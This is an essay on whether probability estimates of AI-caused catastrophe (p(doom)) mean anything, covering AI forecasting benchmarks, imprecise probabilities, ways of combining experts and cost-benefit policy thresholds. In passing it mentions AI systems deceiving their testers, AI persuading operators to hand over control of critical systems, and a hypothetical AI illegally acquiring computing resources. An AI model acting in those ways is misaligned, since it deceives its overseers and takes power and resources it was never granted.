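If human records can't settle the matter, AI models might seem a better source. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) tests AI systems on questions whose answers nobody knows yet. In October 2025 superforecasters were still ahead, with a Brier score of 0.081 against 0.101 for the best model (*AI forecasting in 2026*, 2026). In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the benchmark, announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several systems had probably caught up. In September, AI systems took first, second and fifth place in the Metaculus Cup, a tournament with hundreds of entrants (Hindustan Times, *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*).

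Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' services, objected to the benchmark result in *Not So Fast*. The superforecasters had answered only once, in July 2024, and largely alone, although they normally discuss and update their forecasts. The company also suspected AI systems of copying. Half of the benchmark's questions come from prediction markets and similar sites, and forecasters see the market price from ten days before their answers are due.

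Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, tested how much forecasters added to those prices. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than if they had repeated the price they were shown. None did demonstrably better once Dominus allowed for the number of tests, though the top AI system and the superforecasters came closest. The finding that the best systems match superforecasters still holds, because the superforecasters saw market prices too, but the results show how much forecasters depend on having a starting estimate. On the benchmark's scale, always answering 50% on market questions scores 50 points, and repeating the price scores about 71. The benchmark's own basic models, which can't look up news, scored 68 with the price and 51.5 without it.

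No such price exists for extinction, and the nearest thing a model can find is other people's p(doom).

### Why 241 models can agree and still be wrong

In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute launched the Automated AI Risk Outlook, a set of forecasts by four leading models. Each model searches the web, reads sources and gives probabilities with a short explanation, according to the Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026). The Institute repeats the process every week and reports the median.

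*Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reported the first results. The models' median forecasts of the chance that AI will cause a global catastrophe were 0.47% by 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100. Individual models' forecasts for 2050 ranged from 1.5% (Anthropic's Opus 5) to 7.5% (OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra). The medians for 2050 and 2100 were two to three times as high as the 2% and 5% that the Institute's human experts had given a few months earlier.

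A much larger group of models gave more uniform answers to a different question. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 models from 33 developers the AI researchers' survey question about extinction or permanent disempowerment, which has no time limit. The median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of the models' answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. The middle 90% of the human researchers' answers ranged from 0% to 70%.

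Agreement among 241 forecasters would be impressive if each had worked the answer out separately. Suppose each model's error has variance σ², a measure of how large its errors typically are, and that a share *r* of this variance comes from a source all the models have in common. The average of *n* models then has an error variance of

σ² × (*r* + (1 − *r*)/*n*).

Averaging 241 models with independent errors reduces the error variance to 1/241 of a single model's. If the models share half of that variance, averaging reduces it only to about half, which two independent models would achieve. Adding another thousand models would hardly help. The spread of the answers doesn't reveal the shared error, because that error moves them all in the same direction.

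Kauk concludes that the models' answers are not independent judgments. Developers train the models on much of the same text, which includes published answers to this question. The models' 10% lies between the human survey's median of 5% and its mean of 16.2%. About 18% of the models' explanations mentioned surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources, and others may have drawn on them without saying so.

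Two of Kauk's other findings could suggest that the models' estimates carry real information about the risk. Newer models agreed more closely, and more expensive ones, which tend to be more capable, gave higher estimates. The typical estimate rose from 7% among the cheapest models to 13.2% among the most expensive. More capable models may assess the danger more accurately, but newer models may also agree because their training data overlap more, and price is only a rough guide to ability. Letting models reason for longer hardly changed their estimates, though the ranges they gave extended to higher risks. Kauk suggests a better test, which is to train models without the published estimates and see whether they still answer 10%.

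Even an independent model would need skills that the benchmarks don't measure. Scott Alexander reported on Astral Codex Ten in 2026 that the Forecasting Research Institute had found, about a year earlier, that models did significantly worse on conditional forecasts than on ordinary ones. Specialists there thought the models had improved but were still behind the top superforecasters. The Automated AI Risk Outlook also publishes conditional forecasts. Each model's estimate of the probability of a catastrophe by 2030 was about 1.4 times as high on the condition that AI improved faster over the next six months than that model's median forecast. Nobody has shown that such adjustments are accurate.

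Governments mostly want to know what a policy would cause, and forecasts of that are even harder to test. The Institute is experimenting with Freeciv, a strategy game about building civilisations. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and play on, then compare the effect of the change with a model's forecast.

AI progress seems unusually hard for forecasters of every kind to predict. In the summer of 2026, according to Alexander, top human and AI forecasters gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a famous set of mathematics problems, by the end of the year. AI then solved one. Some specialists regard the run of underestimates since 2022 as a single large error that needn't recur. Others suspect that the usual method, starting from past rates and adjusting slightly, works badly for AI. Asking a model to adopt the views of people who expect rapid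 progress doesn't solve the problem, because the model raises all its AI-related estimates without working out what rapid progress would lead to.

Long-range forecasting is the hardest skill to check. Alexander's ideal test would remove everything a model knows about modern events and then ask it to predict them. *AI forecasting in 2026* warns that if a model is only told to pretend it doesn't know the outcome, what it knows still affects its answers. A model trained only on old documents would avoid that problem, and researchers could score its forecasts over decades. But humanity survived every period they could use, so the test could not check the model's forecasts of extinction.

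## Does a single number for an unprecedented event mean anything?

Nobody can support a p(doom) estimate with a base rate, a tested calculation or a good forecasting record. Critics conclude that the number reflects only how worried the speaker is. Defenders answer that any forecast of a one-off event is a degree of belief, and that people who refuse to state theirs still have one.

### A guess that looks like a measurement

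In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that stating a probability does not by itself give people a reason to believe it. They use the example of two computer scientists announcing an 80% chance that aliens will land on Earth within ten years. Most people would ask for evidence before changing their plans. People trust percentages because most of the ones they see come from a method, such as counting car accidents, but someone can state a percentage without having a method.

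A forecaster can try to convince a sceptic with past cases, a theory or her own judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor think judgement can't replace the other two, because a forecaster who relies on it still needs past cases or a theory but no longer has to show them. They looked at the reasons that participants in the 2022 tournament gave and found the kind of speculation anyone might offer, such as that AI might persuade the operators of critical systems to hand over control, or that it might look for resources in space and leave the Earth alone.

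They also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who believe AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and in AI safety circles a high p(doom) can signal commitment. Some scoring rules also set an unlimited penalty for giving 0% to something that then happens, so an unsure forecaster has a reason to lean upward. Leaning upward may not be an error, though, because someone who thinks a risk is equally likely to be 0.01% or 1% gets the best expected score by reporting the mean, about 0.5%, which is also the right figure for betting.

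The Cosmos Institute essay compares p(doom) with early estimates of how deadly Covid-19 was. Doctors could count hospital admissions, and epidemiologists had models connecting admissions to deaths and could check those models as people died. AI researchers can measure how often an AI system deceives its testers, but they have no model connecting deception in a laboratory to human extinction. A forecaster can therefore swap one route to disaster for another and raise her estimate from 5% to 7.5%, and no observation will contradict either figure. The essay also uses the philosopher Alan Hájek's point that the reference class problem affects degrees of belief as well as frequencies, because a forecaster still has to decide what kind of event extinction by AI would be.

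Even an accurate number can distract people from a more useful question. Tim Harford, an economist who writes for the Financial Times, gives the example of planners at a mainframe computer company who carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power. Their forecast may have been right, but they hadn't asked whether people would want that power in mainframes or in laptops and games consoles. Similarly, someone who knew that p(doom) was 10% still wouldn't know how AI might kill people or what would prevent it. Harford wonders whether people who trade these estimates are starting a serious conversation about AI or avoiding one.

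### What a credence commits someone to

Critics of the numbers also make judgements about the risk. In The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026), the Oxford philosopher Carissa Véliz says that predictions vary widely "because we are clueless", but she thinks the superforecasters' low figures are probably closer to the truth than the higher ones. One figure can be closer to the truth than another only if both describe something. Narayanan and Kapoor write that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, and a reader asked how they could be confident of that if the uncertainty goes in both directions. A defender of numbers would ask them how large an increase they expect. Without a figure, their view of the risk is harder for others to challenge.

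*In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*, a post by Scott Alexander on Astral Codex Ten, argues that words are a poor substitute for numbers. "Very unlikely" describes both a human landing on Pluto by 2050 and a human landing in the Andromeda galaxy, although the second would require new laws of physics. Percentages allow about a hundred levels of confidence, while phrases like "somewhat unlikely" allow perhaps four. Carlsmith gave figures for a similar reason.

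Alexander also rejects the idea that people need a lot of evidence before stating a probability. He would give heads a 50% chance for a coin he knows is fair, for a coin he knows is biased but not which way, and for an unknown process whose two outcomes somebody has secretly labelled "heads" and "tails". The 50% describes the balance between the outcomes, and anyone who wants to know how much evidence supports it can ask. He thinks people know enough about AI to move away from 50%, because most technologies haven't destroyed the world, but compared with a new way of cracking walnuts, AI is more likely to do so.

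Alexander offers to call the number a "shmrobability" if critics still object to the word "probability". He describes a team of forecasters whose 17% predictions come true about 17% of the time. An oil trader who used their numbers would do better than one who guessed, whatever the numbers were called. The Cosmos Institute essay replies that a new name doesn't give p(doom) the track record that makes the team's 17% useful. It argues that people should stop multiplying p(doom) by billions of lives if the number is a rough shorthand, and should hold it to the standards for policy inputs if it is a serious one.

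The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Narayanan and Kapoor largely agree with Alexander that one-off events can have probabilities, and object only that these estimates have so little support. Alexander agrees that people should be less confident in probabilities about AI than in probabilities about Mars landings or elections.

A degree of belief gets its meaning from the choices it supports. Nobody could collect on a bet on doom, but ordinary decisions can give some evidence of how likely a person thinks it is. The Irish Times asked whether anyone should still pay into a pension. Suppose a pension will eventually return €3 for every €1 saved. A 10% chance that nobody will be alive to collect it lowers the expected return to €2.70, so saving still makes sense. A 90% chance lowers it to €0.30. A person who says 90% and saves as before may be saving out of caution or habit, or may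 not believe the number. Choices like this can distinguish a belief of 10% from one of 90%, but not from one of 12%.

The mathematician Timothy Gowers describes putting off the subject because a high estimate would oblige him to act. He asked himself whether, if he came to believe that AI had a 30% chance of killing everyone within five years, he could look his one-year-old grandson in the face without trying hard to reduce that risk.

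His essay also shows how a newcomer's view changes. He thinks of the debate as layers, starting with the arguments that first come to mind, then the standard replies, then the replies to those. In January 2025 he doubted the danger mainly because he thought an AI would need wants of its own before it could want to kill anyone, an argument he now puts in the first layer. In 2026 he read Soares and Yudkowsky's book within a day, learned disturbing details of the Hugging Face break-in and had to start his essay again. He had already joined the advisory panel of the new Mathematical AI Safety Institute because he didn't know how worried he ought to be, and he still calls himself "far too uncertain" to argue for a particular position. An estimate from somebody in his situation would depend heavily on how many layers he had read, which a listener couldn't tell from the number.

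### A range instead of a point

Someone very uncertain about an unprecedented event may see no reason to choose 5% over 15%. In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where people can calculate the odds, from uncertainty, where they can't. Many Bayesians, who treat probabilities as degrees of belief, reply that people can always state some degree of belief, so the distinction disappears. Supporters of imprecise probabilities take a middle position and allow a degree of belief to be a range.

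Mahtani's *Imprecise Probabilities* gives the example of snow in London on a New Year's Day some years ahead. A sensible person might put the chance somewhere between 10% and 40%, and the chance of snow on Midsummer's Day between 1% and 5%. She would be sure that snow was more likely on New Year's Day without having an exact figure for either day. Some philosophers think she would be wrong to have an exact figure. Isaac Levi wrote that, given some evidence, a definite number would be "unwarranted and arbitrary" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities*).

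The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) explains the idea by representing one person's beliefs as a committee whose members each have a precise probability for everything. The person believes whatever all the members agree on and has no exact credence where they disagree. This separates the balance of the evidence (which way it points) from its weight (how much of it there is), which a single number does not do. Every member gives 50% for Alexander's fair coin, but their answers might range from 0% to 100% for a coin the person knows nothing about.

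Many people act on that difference. In an experiment devised by Daniel Ellsberg, an urn holds 90 marbles, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are blue or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, but would also rather bet on "blue or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No single set of probabilities fits both choices, because the first implies that red is more likely than blue and the second implies the reverse. If probabilities can be ranges, red has a probability of exactly 1/3 and blue anything from 0 to 2/3, and a dislike of unknown odds would explain both choices. Some researchers offer a simpler explanation, that people suspect whoever offers the bet of rigging the urn.

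Reducing the committee to a range also loses information. The probabilities of blue and yellow each range from 0 to 2/3, but the separate ranges don't show that every member knows the two add up to exactly 2/3. This could matter for AI. Suppose the members put the risk at 2%, 10% and 40% if AI development continues at full speed, and at 1%, 5% and 20% if it slows down. The ranges "2–40%" and "1–20%" overlap, so someone who reports them seems unsure whether slowing down helps, even though every member thinks it would halve the risk. Someone who reports only the middle member's 10% and 5% shows the halving but hides how unsure she is about how high the risk is.

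Ranges have drawbacks too. Mahtani cites work arguing that no scoring rule for ranges can give forecasters a strict incentive to be honest. A forecaster who always answers "0–100%" is never wrong, but the answer is useless, and it can't change in response to evidence. If a discovery triples everyone's odds of doom, a committee whose estimates ranged from 1% to 50% will now range from about 3% to 75%, but a range of 0–100% will stay the same.

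Ranges can also seem to permit foolish choices. Suppose one bet wins $15 if a claim is false and loses $10 if it is true, and a second bet does the opposite. Anyone who takes both is certain to gain $5. But a person whose credence runs from 10% to 80% might turn down each in turn, because the first bet has a negative expected value at 80% and the second has one at 10%. Supporters of ranges can answer that she should judge the two bets as a package, which is worth accepting at every probability in her range.

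Somebody then has to choose the ends of the range, and Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, doubts that anyone can do this for AI. He discusses a model in which humanity survives if any one of four protections works: AI never becomes extremely powerful, people ban research into such AI, its goals turn out to be harmless, or people can detect and disable dangerous systems. If each has a 50% chance of working when the ones before it have failed, the risk is 0.5⁴, or 6.25%. But there may be protections nobody has thought of. A fifth with the same 50% chance would halve the risk to 3.1%, and a total of eight would reduce it to 0.39%. Since nobody knows how many there are, Grossi concludes that we probably can't give even a range, only a figure that depends on what we assume about the unknown protections.

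That argument depends heavily on the 50%. A forecaster who gives all the unknown protections together a 10% chance of working gets 5.6%, close to the original figure. She may also think there are dangers nobody has thought of, which would push the risk back up. But she would have to justify her 10%, and Grossi argues that she has no basis for it. He also shows that the known protections may depend on each other. If people need well-behaved AI to detect dangerous AI, the failure of the third protection makes the fourth less likely to work. In one version of his calculation, this raises the risk from 6.25% to 9.4%.

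### Belief, plausibility and ignorance

Andrew Lohn, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, wants experts to state their ignorance separately from their probability estimates. He illustrates this by asking how likely a six-sided die is to land on a star when you have seen only three of its sides, one with a star and two blank.

You know that one of the six sides has a star, so the evidence supports a star to a degree of 1/6, or 17%. Lohn calls this belief. You also know that two sides are blank, so up to four could have stars. Lohn calls the resulting 4/6, or 67%, plausibility. If you have to give a single probability, you may answer 1/3, because one of the three sides you have seen has a star. Belief and plausibility come from Dempster–Shafer theory, a branch of mathematics developed in the 1960s and 1970s.

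Applied to AI, an expert's view becomes three numbers that add up to 1: certainty that a catastrophe will happen (*C*), certainty that it won't (*N*), and ignorance (*I*). Belief in a catastrophe is *C*. Its plausibility is *C* + *I*, which is whatever remains after subtracting the evidence against it. Lohn calculates the probability from the first two numbers alone:

*p* = *C* / (*C* + *N*).

For the die, the triplet is [1/6, 2/6, 3/6] and the formula gives 1/3.

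The formula can give two experts the same p(doom) of 25% even when their evidence is very different. The first has the triplet [0.25, 0.75, 0]. She thinks she knows everything relevant, and catastrophe has a plausibility of only 25%. The second has the triplet [0.001, 0.003, 0.996]. He has almost no evidence either way, and catastrophe has a plausibility of 99.7% because hardly anything rules it out. A government might respond to the first by preparing for a known risk and to the second by paying for research.

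People with the same belief can also give very different probabilities. Lohn shows that the sceptical and worried groups in the 2023 adversarial collaboration, with starting medians of 0.1% and 25%, could both have had a belief in catastrophe of 0.0005. The sceptics' triplet would be [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] and the worried group's [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998]. The groups would then agree about the evidence for doom and disagree only about the evidence against it. Nobody asked the groups for their beliefs, so this is only a possibility, and Lohn expects that the worried group's belief was higher.

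The formula for *p* is the weakest part of the proposal because it ignores *I*, which amounts to assuming that the missing evidence would look like the evidence already seen. For the second expert, that means applying a 1-to-3 ratio from 0.4% of the evidence to all of it. If he instead split his ignorance evenly between catastrophe and safety, his probability would be almost 50%. An expert with the triplet [0.25, 0, 0.75], who has some evidence for catastrophe and none against, would get a probability of 100%. These results support Lohn's general argument, since a probability can depend heavily on an unstated assumption about what nobody knows. But they also mean an analyst can't safely convert between triplets and probabilities with a single formula.

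### Combining experts who disagree

Lohn explains conflicting evidence with characters from the board game Cluedo. Mrs Peacock, a witness you consider 80% reliable, accuses Colonel Mustard of murder. Your belief in his guilt is 80%, but your belief in his innocence is zero, because if she is unreliable you have learned nothing. Then Miss Scarlett, who is 75% reliable, accuses Professor Plum. If there was only one killer, the witnesses can't both be reliable. Yet multiplying their reliabilities assigns 0.8 × 0.75, or 60%, to that impossible combination. The remaining 40% is made up of 20% where only Mrs Peacock is reliable, 15% where only Miss Scarlett is, and 5% where neither is.

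Dempster's rule discards the impossible 60% and scales the remaining 40% up to 100%. Belief in Mustard's guilt rises from 20% to 50%, belief in Plum's rises from 15% to 37.5%, and the remaining 12.5% is ignorance. Yager's rule adds the 60% to ignorance instead, so the two beliefs stay at 20% and 15% and ignorance rises to 65%.

The same rules can combine AI experts' estimates. Suppose one expert is 15% certain of a catastrophe and another is 20% certain. The result depends on what the remaining 85% and 80% represent, and Lohn tries three assumptions. In the third, an analyst considers each expert only 30% reliable, so the triplets become [0.045, 0.255, 0.7] and [0.06, 0.24, 0.7].

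| What the rest stands for | Rule | Combined belief | Combined plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Dempster or Yager | 32% | 100% |
| Certainty of no catastrophe | Dempster | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| Certainty of no catastrophe | Yager | 3% | 32% |
| Mostly ignorance (30% reliable) | Dempster | 7.8% | 58% |
| Mostly ignorance (30% reliable) | Yager | 7.6% | 59% |
| Mostly ignorance (30% reliable) | Logarithmic pooling | 5.2% | 75% |

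In the first row, the experts have separate reasons to expect a catastrophe and none against it, so their combined belief is higher than either expert's own, at 1 − 0.85 × 0.80 = 32%. In the second row, they also have strong reasons against it, which reinforce each other, so their combined belief drops to 4.2%. An analyst who knew only that the experts had answered "15%" and "20%" could therefore get a combined belief anywhere from 3% to 32%.

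Dempster's and Yager's rules both assume that the experts have independent evidence. Logarithmic pooling, in the last row, is for experts who have judged the same evidence differently, and its result lies between their individual views. The choice matters for AI, where many experts have read the same few arguments. If 20 people each had the triplet [0.15, 0, 0.85] because they had all read the same book, Dempster's rule would count them as 20 independent sources and raise belief in catastrophe to 96%, while pooling would leave it at 15%.

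Lohn admits that the rules sometimes give strange results. In an AI version of a famous example by the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh, one expert is 99% certain of extinction and 1% certain of a permanent dystopia, while another is 99% certain that all will go well and 1% certain of the dystopia. Dystopia is the only outcome both experts consider possible, so Dempster's rule assigns it 100% certainty. Yager's rule assigns nearly all the weight to ignorance, which is more sensible here.

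No rule is always the right one, and Lohn thinks the larger difficulty is that belief and plausibility are still attempts to quantify the unknowable. Experts may be worse at estimating them than at estimating probabilities, which they have practised more. He thinks the benefit of using these measures is in communication. He would still ask experts for a probability, but also ask how strong the evidence is that a catastrophe will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't. Researchers could easily add those two questions to their next survey.

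### What would show that a p(doom) was wrong?

The Cosmos Institute essay asks what outcome would refute somebody who puts the risk at 30%. Neither a good nor a bad outcome would, because the forecast allows for both. The same is true of any single forecast strictly between 0% and 100%, but the outcome can still count heavily against an extreme forecast with a deadline. If one person gave a 95% chance of doom by 2030 and another gave 5%, survival until 2031 would favour the second by 19 to 1.

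*Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities* points out an extra problem with estimates that include humanity's permanent loss of power. Nobody could ever confirm that the loss was permanent, because humanity might still recover, however long it had been out of power.

We can find some errors in an estimate before we know the outcome. A person who gives 5% to existential catastrophe from AI and 8% to extinction by AI has made a mistake, because existential catastrophe includes extinction. An estimate can also rest on an argument that turns out to be wrong, as Gowers decided about his own argument from wants. But an estimate can still be far off even after someone has fixed every inconsistency and bad argument behind it.

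The best remaining test is to find an event that both sides agree would have to come before a catastrophe. *Unprecedented Catastrophes* gives the example of an AI system illegally acquiring $100 million worth of computing resources on its own. Suppose a worried person gives this a 60% chance by 2030 and a sceptic gives it 5%. If it happens by then, the evidence favours the worried person's view by 12 to 1, and if it doesn't, the sceptic's by about 2.4 to 1.

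For this to work, both people must also agree beforehand on what the event would mean. If a new model finds a huge number of security flaws, one person may worry that it could break in anywhere, while the other may expect it to help fix the flaws before criminals find them. The same news would then push their estimates further apart. The 2023 adversarial collaboration looked hard for shared tests and found none that would narrow the gap much, which supports the critics.

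A commenter on the essay objected that its argument proved too much. If the inhabitants of a planet that no meteor had ever struck saw one the size of the Moon approaching, they would surely be justified in predicting extinction. The essay's author agreed, because the inhabitants would already understand gravity and collisions, whereas people who argue about AI disagree about the mechanism itself. The commenter had anticipated this reply, arguing that the world is full of evidence about algorithms, economics and politics, and that a patient enough reasoner could use it to settle the question. The author answered that evidence helps only if the rival theories predict different things. Neither of them can show how much of today's evidence meets that condition. But if people with opposing theories made different predictions about the next few years, and their estimates of doom moved closer as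 the results came in, the critics' main objection would be much weaker.

### What a change from 5% to 15% conveys

A change in one person's estimate can be more informative than its level. If someone raises her estimate of doom from 5% to 15%, the odds rise from 1:19 to 3:17, a factor of about 3.4. If she is reasoning consistently and still means the same thing by "doom", she has learned something that she considers about 3.4 times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that isn't. Other people could agree with her about this evidence and still disagree about the risk. Someone who started at 0.1% would move to only 0.3%, and someone who started at 50% would move to 77%.

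Forecasts of ordinary events show how useful changes in a probability can be. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the crowd's probability that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 was 34% in mid-December 2021, 45% in late January and 70% by 11 February, while newspapers were still publishing confident articles on both sides. Russia invaded on 24 February. Anyone following the forecast could see that forecasters found the new evidence increasingly alarming.

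A p(doom) can also rise from 5% to 15% for reasons unrelated to evidence. The speaker may have started counting permanent disempowerment as well as extinction, extended the time limit, or lost hope that governments will act. She may also be in a different mood, which was enough to move Carlsmith's central estimate between 1% and 10%, an elevenfold change in the odds. A rise from 5% to 15% multiplies the odds by only about 3.4, so on its own it is weak evidence that anything besides the speaker's own thinking has changed. If she says what she learned, her listeners can judge whether to raise their own odds by the same factor.

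## How should decisions be made if the number cannot be trusted?

People can sometimes agree on a precaution without agreeing on the risk. Suppose a measure costs C and removes a share *r* of the risk of a loss L, and the loss has probability *p* if nobody takes the measure. The expected benefit is *p* × *r* × L, so the measure is worth taking if

*p* > C / (*r* × L).

If C is a ten-thousandth of L and the measure removes 10% of the risk, the threshold is 0.1%. Nearly every published long-range estimate is higher than that. Even the sceptics in the 2023 adversarial collaboration, whose median was 0.12%, would narrowly support the measure, though Thorstad, at 0.00002%, would not. If C is a hundredth of L, the threshold is 10%, and the decision depends on which estimate of *p* is used. The AI researchers who answered the 2023 survey gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, so they seem to favour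 the measure if you use the mean but not if you use the median.

These fractions can be converted into dollars. US agencies generally value a life at $10 million when they set safety rules, according to Gilson (2026), so the lives of about 340 million Americans come to $3.4 quadrillion. A ten-thousandth of that is $340 billion, a little over 1% of the country's annual output (GDP). A hundredth is $34 trillion, more than a full year's output. Safety research and better monitoring would cost far less than $340 billion. Stopping AI development for many years might cost $34 trillion if AI would otherwise have made people much richer.

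A reader of Hanania thought that a 2% and a 17% chance of extinction justify much the same policy. That is true for any measure worth taking even when the chance is below 2%, but not for one worth taking only when the chance is at least 10%.

The formula also depends on *r*, which people discuss much less than *p*. If the first measure removes 0.1% of the risk instead of 10%, its threshold rises from 0.1% to 10%. If a measure makes catastrophe more likely, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect of restrictions on AI development, no value of *p* justifies it.

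### How much is it worth paying?

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones starts from the same $10 million value per life and calculates that removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per person (about $85,000). Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic, when the mortality risk was about 0.3%. Jones's baseline counts only people alive today, so it doesn't depend on how much we value future generations.

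But $100,000 is the price of removing the whole risk, and nobody knows how to do that. Jones assumes that spending could remove at most half of the risk, and that spending a full year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. In his model, the best response to a 1% risk is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years. He also ran 10 million simulations with different inputs. The best amount averaged 8.1% of GDP a year, but it was zero in a third of the simulations, because the risk was tiny or the spending achieved too little.

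The positive figures look too high. Ten years at 15.8% would cost about $134,000 per person and lower the risk from 1% to 0.67%. At $10 million a life, that reduction is worth only about $33,000. The model apparently compares the benefit of ten years' spending with the cost of one year's. By the threshold formula, spending a year's GDP to remove a quarter of the risk makes sense only if the risk is above

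$85,000 / (0.25 × $10,000,000) = 3.4%,

which is more than three times his baseline. Cheaper measures can still pass easily. A single payment of 1% of GDP, or $850 per person, would be worthwhile if it removed just a hundredth of a 1% risk. So Jones has a good case for spending much more on measures that work, but nobody has measured how much of the risk any measure removes.

Economists have also calculated how much risk faster growth would justify. The answer depends heavily on risk aversion, which in these models describes how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. With logarithmic utility, a fairly low level of risk aversion, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, so a large enough boom can make up for a large risk of death. With higher risk aversion, well-being has a ceiling, and people in rich countries may already be close to it.

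Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, suppose that AI would raise growth from 1.75% to 30% a year but might kill everyone at the start. With logarithmic utility, a planner acting for all of humanity would accept a 45% risk of extinction. At the level of risk aversion they find most realistic, the limit falls to 0.28%, and at a somewhat higher level it is about 0.001%. Slides by Jones (2025) give similar results for growth of 10% a year, with a limit of 33% under logarithmic utility and 2% or less under higher risk aversion. But if AI also halved death rates, even quite risk-averse people would accept a 25% risk, because they value longer lives much more than extra consumption.

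Two people who both put the risk at 5% could therefore disagree about whether to build the technology, and no discovery about AI would settle their argument. Growiec and Prettner add that the decision whether to take the risk on everyone else's behalf will probably fall to a few political leaders and company heads who seem unusually tolerant of this kind of risk.

### Big bang, low bar

The philosopher Huw Price argues in *Big Bang, Low Bar* that people set the standard of proof in the wrong place. He holds that the worse a possible failure would be, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. Emergency rooms already work this way. They admit many people who turn out not to be having a heart attack, because sending home someone who is having one is a far worse mistake. Criminal courts lean the other way and let some guilty people go, because convicting an innocent person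 is worse. Price concludes that people who want to set aside the risk from AI carry the heavier burden of proof. He criticises the journal *Nature* for telling readers in an editorial to stop talking about an AI doomsday, when its editors couldn't have been certain enough to justify that.

He suggests commercial aviation as a standard. With about 100,000 flights a day and three serious accidents a year, there is roughly one accident per 10 million flights, which he regards as a very crude upper limit on acceptable risk to the whole species.

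The obvious objection is Pascal's mugging, in which an unarmed mugger promises a reward so enormous that even a minute chance of receiving it seems to justify handing over your wallet. Similarly, if L is large enough, C/(*r* × L) falls almost to zero, and anyone who can describe a terrible enough disaster can demand any precaution. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor see this danger in arguments that count every person who might ever live, and compare them to Pascal's wager, in which any chance that God exists is reason enough to believe.

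Price answers that a claim should count only if it comes from people with relevant expertise, and that the probabilities experts give for an AI disaster are "very far from tiny". This reply meets the mugging objection only if the estimates are at least roughly right. A critic who thinks they are guesses won't accept a figure of 5% just because an expert gave it. But someone who wants to ignore the risk needs good grounds for thinking it is below the threshold, and an argument strong enough to rule out a 0.1% chance of disaster is hard to find for a technology nobody has built.

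The probability of disaster needed to justify action also depends on the action proposed. A small chance is enough to justify a research programme, but it may not justify a ban, which could itself do terrible harm if AI would have cured common diseases. Price's argument works best against ignoring the risk, which is how he uses it. A limit of 1 in 10 million would be impossible to apply as a rule for approving technology, because nobody could show that advanced AI, or a ban on it, met that standard.

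### Reasons the public can examine

Narayanan and Kapoor agree that the arithmetic is powerful, which is why it worries them. With billions of lives at stake, a government that believed in a 1% risk could justify raising safety spending many times over or stopping AI development altogether. They think it would be very unwise to do either because of an estimate with no method behind it.

*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* bases its objection partly on democracy. A government that limits what people may do has to give reasons, whereas someone who publishes odds for the Kentucky Derby doesn't, because people can ignore the odds. The paper appeals to the liberal principle that a state should not restrict freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Reasons matter most when a policy imposes a heavy burden that falls more on some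 people than on others. The paper's example is a ban on releasing AI models openly, for anyone to download and modify. Small companies that depend on such models would lose a lot, and a government would have to persuade them to accept that loss for the sake of a speculative risk. The argument doesn't apply to decisions made by companies and other private actors, who may find the forecasts helpful.

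Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that fit a range of estimates and do more good than harm even if the risk is negligible. The formula's threshold for such policies is therefore zero. Better protection of power stations against hackers might qualify, since criminals and foreign governments also attack them. They also want governments to respond faster to new evidence.

This advice avoids one kind of mistake but allows another. The table compares doing nothing with two measures, a cheap one that removes 10% of the risk and a costly one that removes 60%. Each figure is the cost of the measure plus the remaining expected loss, as a percentage of L.

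| | Risk is 0.01% | Risk is 1% | Risk is 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.01 | 1.00 | 20.00 |
| Cheap measure (costs 0.01% of L) | 0.02 | 0.91 | 18.01 |
| Costly measure (costs 1% of L) | 1.00 | 1.40 | 9.00 |

The cheap measure is never much worse than doing nothing. But if the risk is 20%, it leaves people about twice as badly off as the expensive one would. A government that takes only the cheap measure is acting as though the risk were below about 2%, even if it hasn't stated a number.

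Uncertainty also counts against Narayanan and Kapoor's advice that governments should reject limits on AI development, because if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be sure that it is too low to justify limits. They could reply that the burden of proof lies with whoever wants to use the power of the state. But a company that builds a dangerous system imposes a risk on people who never agreed to it and who could reasonably reject the company's belief that the system is safe. The public seems to be owed reasons for permitting a risk as well as for restricting one. Those reasons can be test results, incidents and an explanation of how harm would happen, which people can examine without accepting anybody's p(doom).

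### What counts as foreseeable in law

Courts have long had to judge precautions without knowing the probability of an accident. In negligence cases, an injured person must normally show that the harm was reasonably foreseeable and that the defendant failed to take reasonable care. According to Lawfare, AI developers already owe reasonable care to everyone their activities foreseeably put at risk.

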